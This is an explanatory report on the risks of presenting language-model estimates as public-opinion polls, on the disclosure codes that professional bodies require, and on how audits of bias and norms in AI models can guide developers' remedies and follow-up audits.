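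But people don't always follow a reported majority. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that another of the fake polls put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and that Crowley won by half a point. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that genuine polls had also shown Hong ahead by double digits, creating "an air of inevitability" around her. We can't tell how the race would have gone without the polls. The vote showed that they were wrong, but people don't vote on norms such as whether to laugh at interviews, so a false report about a norm can go uncorrected for years.

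The damage could be greatest for societies that models already misrepresent. If a newspaper presented the models' low estimates of moral concern in Nigeria and Morocco as survey results, foreigners could come to think less of people in those countries, and people there could come to think less of each other.

### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's members changed its code of ethics in June 2026 to address simulated opinion. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data, and must identify any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion. They must also disclose how many people responded, how they generated any synthetic responses, which tasks AI performed, and whether and how people checked its work. Rothschild and colleagues, who proposed the AI disclosures, advise against reporting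 the number of AI instances because it is a poor indicator of quality. By this standard, the "thousands of individuals" in Heartland Forward's document are little evidence of quality.

The ICC/ESOMAR (2025) international code for market and opinion research is more permissive. It doesn't restrict the word "poll", but when AI or synthetic data played a significant role in published findings, researchers and their clients must disclose this and explain how far humans oversaw the work. The clients' duty matters in cases like Heartland Forward's, where the client published the figures.

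Under the American Insights Association's *Code in Action*, researchers should also tell survey participants clearly if their answers may be used in a simulation. Otherwise, someone who answered one questionnaire may not expect a company to simulate their views on other subjects.

The Pew Research Center goes further and never uses AI to report what the public thinks. In its *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, cites accuracy problems, including that AI estimates represent Republicans less well than Democrats. Kennedy also argues that polls give people a voice, an objection that would remain even if models became perfectly accurate. This objection applies to anyone who claims to report what the public wants, but it applies less to an audit that presents its results as findings about a model.

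Disclosure rules won't stop deliberate fraud. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne kept Median's polls out of their databases because basic information about the methods was missing. But FiftyPlusOne's head of research told Peoples and colleagues that Median could have invented plausible answers to her questions. The rules are more useful against honest but careless reporting, which is the more likely problem with an audit of norms.

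### What a public report should disclose

A reader needs to know at least the following:

- **Source.** Say in the headline or first sentence that the figure is a model's estimate, and don't call it a poll.
- **People.** Give the number of people who answered, even if it is zero.
- **Claim.** Give the population, the date, the kind of norm, and the wording and scale of the question.
- **Method.** Name the model version, say when and how often the researchers asked it, and link to the prompts and answers.
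- **Accuracy.** Compare the estimate with people's answers. If nobody has done so, say that the error is unknown. Don't calculate a margin of error from the number of synthetic respondents.
- **Responsibility.** Say who paid for the work, who did it and who checked it.

One of the worst estimates in the study by Strimling and colleagues shows the difference this makes. Here is a bad report of it:

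> **Poll: Americans can't stand mumbling at the movies**
>
> Americans rate mumbling at the movies just 1.3 out of 9, according to new AI research.

And here is a better one:

> **AI model misjudges how Americans feel about mumbling at the movies**
>
> In May 2025, researchers asked the language model GPT-4.5 how appropriate Americans find mumbling at the movies, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The model estimated an average rating of 1.3, based on five of its own answers and none from people. In January 2023, about 40 Americans recruited online had rated the same behaviour 4.0 on average. They weren't a random sample of the country, but the gap is far too large for the small number of ratings to explain, so the model's estimate is probably wrong.

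The better version still needs a link to the prompt and a note on who funded the work. Someone who reads only the bad headline might glare at the next person who mumbles during a film, and so help create the norm that the model wrongly described.

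## Choosing responsible-AI measures from audit findings

If an audit finds a problem with how a language model treats laughter at job interviews, the developer could collect better data, tell users whose norms the model reflects, or stop employers from using it to screen candidates. Each measure suits a different finding, and the wrong one can fail to fix the problem.

### Matching the measure to the finding

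Imagine an employer that uses one model to advise applicants, to answer managers' questions about etiquette, and to read interview transcripts and recommend whom to invite back. An auditor tests all three uses and gets these (invented) results:

| Test | Result | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what average rating Americans would give to laughing at an interview | The model estimates 3.2, and a new survey finds 4.6 | Use the survey figure, or warn applicants that the estimate is unreliable |
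| Ask whether laughing is acceptable, without naming a country | The answer fits American opinion, but half of the managers work in Japan | State whose norms the answer reflects, ask which country the manager means, or consult the people affected |
| Give the model 200 transcripts with laughter, once with a man's name and once with a woman's | It recommends 60 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women | Change the screening, or stop using the model for it |

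The wrong estimate is a factual error, so better data can correct it. Correcting it probably wouldn't help the women, because a model can estimate the norm perfectly and still treat the same laugh differently depending on the name. A warning wouldn't help them either, since a rejected candidate can't act on it.

The answer that names no country can't be corrected in the same way, because it isn't clear which country's norm would make it right. Disclosure takes little effort and is often sufficient. Consulting people takes much longer and is worthwhile mainly when a default affects many of them.

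The employer should change how it screens candidates, because out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who laugh, the model would recommend 150 more men than women. The employer could remove names from the transcripts, but other details may still reveal a candidate's sex, so the auditor would have to test the new version too. If the gap remains, people should do the screening instead of the model.

### An accurate description is not a training target

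Suppose a survey finds that most managers in some country accept laughter from male job candidates but not from female ones. A model that reports this is accurate. If its developer trained it to judge candidates by the same norm, it would reject more women than men for laughing. If the developer trained it to answer that no such norm exists, women applying for jobs there would lose a useful warning, and anyone trying to change the norm would lose evidence of it. The developer should want the model to describe managers' views accurately when asked about them, and to treat men and women equally when it screens candidates.

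An early system called Delphi shows how easily the two get confused. Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, some from the same collection of rules of thumb that Galarnyk and colleagues used. Users typed in an action, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". People who tried the public demonstration soon found that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman.

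In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat and colleagues (2021) objected to more than a few bad answers from Delphi. They argued that it presented predictions as verdicts on what is right, when the crowd workers' judgements behind them describe what those workers thought. Averaging the judgements also gave the majority's view an authority that nobody had argued for. Delphi's developers had presented it as a research prototype, not as a source of advice. The objection is still a good one, because a reader can't tell from "it's wrong" who thinks so. An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "most American crowd workers would call this wrong".

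### Should public opinion guide how models behave?

Even if surveyed norms aren't automatically the right target, someone has to decide how a model behaves, and currently that is mostly the company that built it. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Supporters of public input argue that a fair process can produce rules that people accept even when they disagree with some of them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that written rules are also easier to debate than the choices of unseen raters.

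The same article notes that such a process is a form of majority rule. A majority may support a rule that harms a minority, and the minority's claim to equal treatment doesn't depend on winning the vote. If 80 percent of the public wanted the screening model to penalise women for laughing, building it that way would still be wrong.

This reply is convincing for decisions about people's rights, but it doesn't show that companies should ignore the public on everything else. Many questions about a model's behaviour, such as how much humour to use or how to present a political dispute, have several acceptable answers. Public input seems a reasonable way to choose among them, as long as the choice respects people's rights. But someone still has to decide which questions have several acceptable answers, and so far companies have done that too.

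It also matters whom a company asks. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) compares treating "the public" as a product's users, as paid study participants, or as anyone who wants to report a problem, and argues that the choice affects which concerns count. For example, a survey of a screening tool's users would reach managers but not the candidates the tool rejected.

### What happened when developers asked

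*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", that a model uses to compare possible responses. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

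To limit majority rule, the researchers sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90 percent of A but 50 percent of B agree with a statement. Overall, 77 percent of people agree, but the score is 0.45, well below the researchers' cutoff of about 0.72.

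This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group. Suppose 5 percent of each group are blind, and all the blind members reject a rule because it would make the chatbot harder for them to use, while everyone else agrees with it. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, so the rule passes easily. In practice, the participants did include a principle favoring responses suited to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution didn't specifically mention. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), Anthropic credits this research for a new principle about disability rights.

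The researchers measured the effects by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. The one with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a question-answering test, but GPT-4 also did well on a test of this kind and still gave Ben the management workshop. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

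On OpinionQA, the public's model resembled Americans of every political leaning 2 to 3 percentage points less than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give opinions more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which isn't the same as one that shares their opinions. An auditor therefore can't infer what people want from a model from their opinions on other topics.

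For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a series of sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec. Running the model again without the Spec would show how much.

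Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It reasoned in part that participants had judged one conversation at a time and might not have considered risks such as large-scale political manipulation. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they wanted, or report whether the changes affected its models' behaviour. The proposals were therefore inferences about people's norms that still needed to be checked with people.

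### Keeping the reasons and the disagreement

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later work from OpenAI, published the criteria that participants in the same study wrote and rated for about 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn about the legal risks and to avoid repeating the stereotype. On average, they also favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold.

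The researchers made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. The list for this prompt includes the legal warning and the challenge to the stereotype but leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone, which are hard to combine. Someone who saw only the short list wouldn't know that participants had wanted both.

Scoring the full list also involves a choice about how to weight each criterion. A criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, its weight is 4 × 2, or 8. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10 × 1, or 10, because nobody else saw it. One person's strong opinion can therefore count for more than the moderate support of 16 people.

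Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores predicted the whole crowd's ranking better, matching about three quarters of its comparisons. The researchers also scored several models from the GPT-5 family, and warned that a higher score isn't always better, since the criteria include the crowd's biases. The scores don't show whether the changes to the Model Spec had any effect.

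Larger datasets now exist. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people vary widely in the responses they prefer. Even a carefully chosen set of default rules will disappoint many of them if it is the only set.

### Using a model to question human decisions

Bao and colleagues propose using models in a way that leaves decisions to people. An employer following their advice would have a model suggest several competing explanations for why some candidates did better than others, and test each one on past decisions. The system would record the gap between the criteria interviewers state and those their decisions seem to reward. It would show managers both sets of criteria and the model's confidence, rather than a single score. The employer would also repeat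 the exercise with several models, prompts and reviewer roles.

Suppose the interviewers write that they value experience, but appear from the log to favour candidates who laugh. A manager could then reread some interviews and decide whether laughter is relevant to the job.

But the log could mislead managers who treat its suggestions as findings. The employer should add a control with shuffled outcomes, which the peer-review study lacked. It should also show the model each pair of candidates in both orders, because the model's judgements in that study were only 77 percent consistent when the order of the papers was reversed. Models tend to share mistakes, so Bao and colleagues sensibly recommend using ones with different training or internal structure, but few employers could arrange that.

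Nobody seems to have tested whether such a log improves decisions. An employer could find out by showing it to a random half of its hiring panels and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

### A catalogue of biased decisions

Most audits of biased decisions look at a few important settings, such as hiring. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched much more widely. They took everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable actions to choose from. The model then made the choice as 20 fictional people from each racial, gender or political group. The measure of bias was

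gap = highest share of any group choosing an action − lowest share of any group choosing it.

If 18 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women choose to chat with the other candidates before an interview, the gap is 0.90 − 0.45, or 0.45.

The search covered 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, and found 506 cases of bias. In one, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In another, 25 percent of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with 100 percent of the other characters.

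These numbers don't show how common bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. When a scenario showed no significant gap, they could have the model write a new one up to three times. Even without any bias, four attempts with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would succeed

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19 percent

of the time, or in about 150 of the 804 combinations. Chance could therefore explain some of the cases, but not most of them.

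The researchers reran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups came out in a similar order in 93 and 94 percent of them. This is good evidence that the choices don't depend on one model. But the reruns used the same fictional people. If their descriptions happened to make the women shyer than the men, leaving the women out of the conversation would be a reasonable choice for all three models. Rerunning the cases with new descriptions would show whether the bias comes from the models' choices or from the way the characters were described.

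The researchers then asked 500 American adults to choose which of two cases more urgently deserved review, collecting 8,010 choices. The highest-ranked case was about socialising before a job interview. But participants who compared the same pair agreed only 52.9 percent of the time, so a small panel's priorities would be mostly noise.

Participants' explanations also support the reply about minorities. Some participants objected to stereotypes, but others dismissed a case because the stereotype seemed true to them. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren at a stranger, one participant complained that this made women look scared, and another thought it was realistic. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, even though the models repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as avoiding others. A developer who fixed only the cases participants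 ranked highest would have left most of the gender identity cases unfixed.

Alexander and colleagues suggest that developers use the cases as regression tests, which check whether an update has brought back an old fault. That seems better than banning a product because of one failed case. The prompts stated each character's group, while a real assistant may have to guess it or may know much more about the user, so a failed case is mainly a reason to test the product itself.

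### Do published audits change products?

The best-known evidence that audits lead companies to improve their products comes from facial analysis. A 2018 audit called Gender Shades found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of these products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group.

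This suggests that naming companies puts pressure on them, but the comparison isn't conclusive. There were no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so we don't know whether their products had improved less. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, and the companies may have improved most on faces like those.

No comparable before-and-after study seems to exist for norms inferred from language models. Publishing audit findings may work less well for these norms, because a company can defend a default stance as a reasonable choice, whereas everyone can agree that a lower error rate is better. Biased decisions are more like the facial analysis case, since the gap between men and women with the same transcript should clearly be zero.

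### Auditing again after the change

Before repeating an audit, the auditor should write down which results the remedy ought to change and which it ought to leave alone. For the employer in the example, the list might look like this:

| Change | Should move | Should not move |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds survey data about interviews | The error of the model's estimates, including for behaviours the new data didn't cover | The share of men and women it recommends |
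| The model asks which country a manager means | The share of answers that specify whose norm they describe | Its estimate for each country |
| The employer changes the screening | The gap between men and women with the same transcript | Its estimate of what managers think, and its ability to tell strong candidates from weak ones |

The last column helps identify measures that only appear to work. A screening model that recommends nobody has no gap in recommendation rates between men and women, but it is useless. If the claim that managers disapprove of women laughing disappears from the model's output, the developer may have hidden the prejudice without making the decisions any fairer.

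The auditor also needs enough data to recognise an improvement. Suppose the gap in recommendations falls from 15 points (60 versus 45 percent) to 6 points (54 versus 48 percent). With 200 transcripts per group in each audit, this 9-point fall has a margin of error of about 14 points if we treat all the results as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 transcripts per group, the margin is about 4 points. Comparing the same transcripts under both names usually makes the estimate more precise.

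Some of those transcripts should be new to the developer. Repeating the old ones helps check whether the known fault is gone, but a developer who has read the first report can tune the model to pass them without improving it more broadly.
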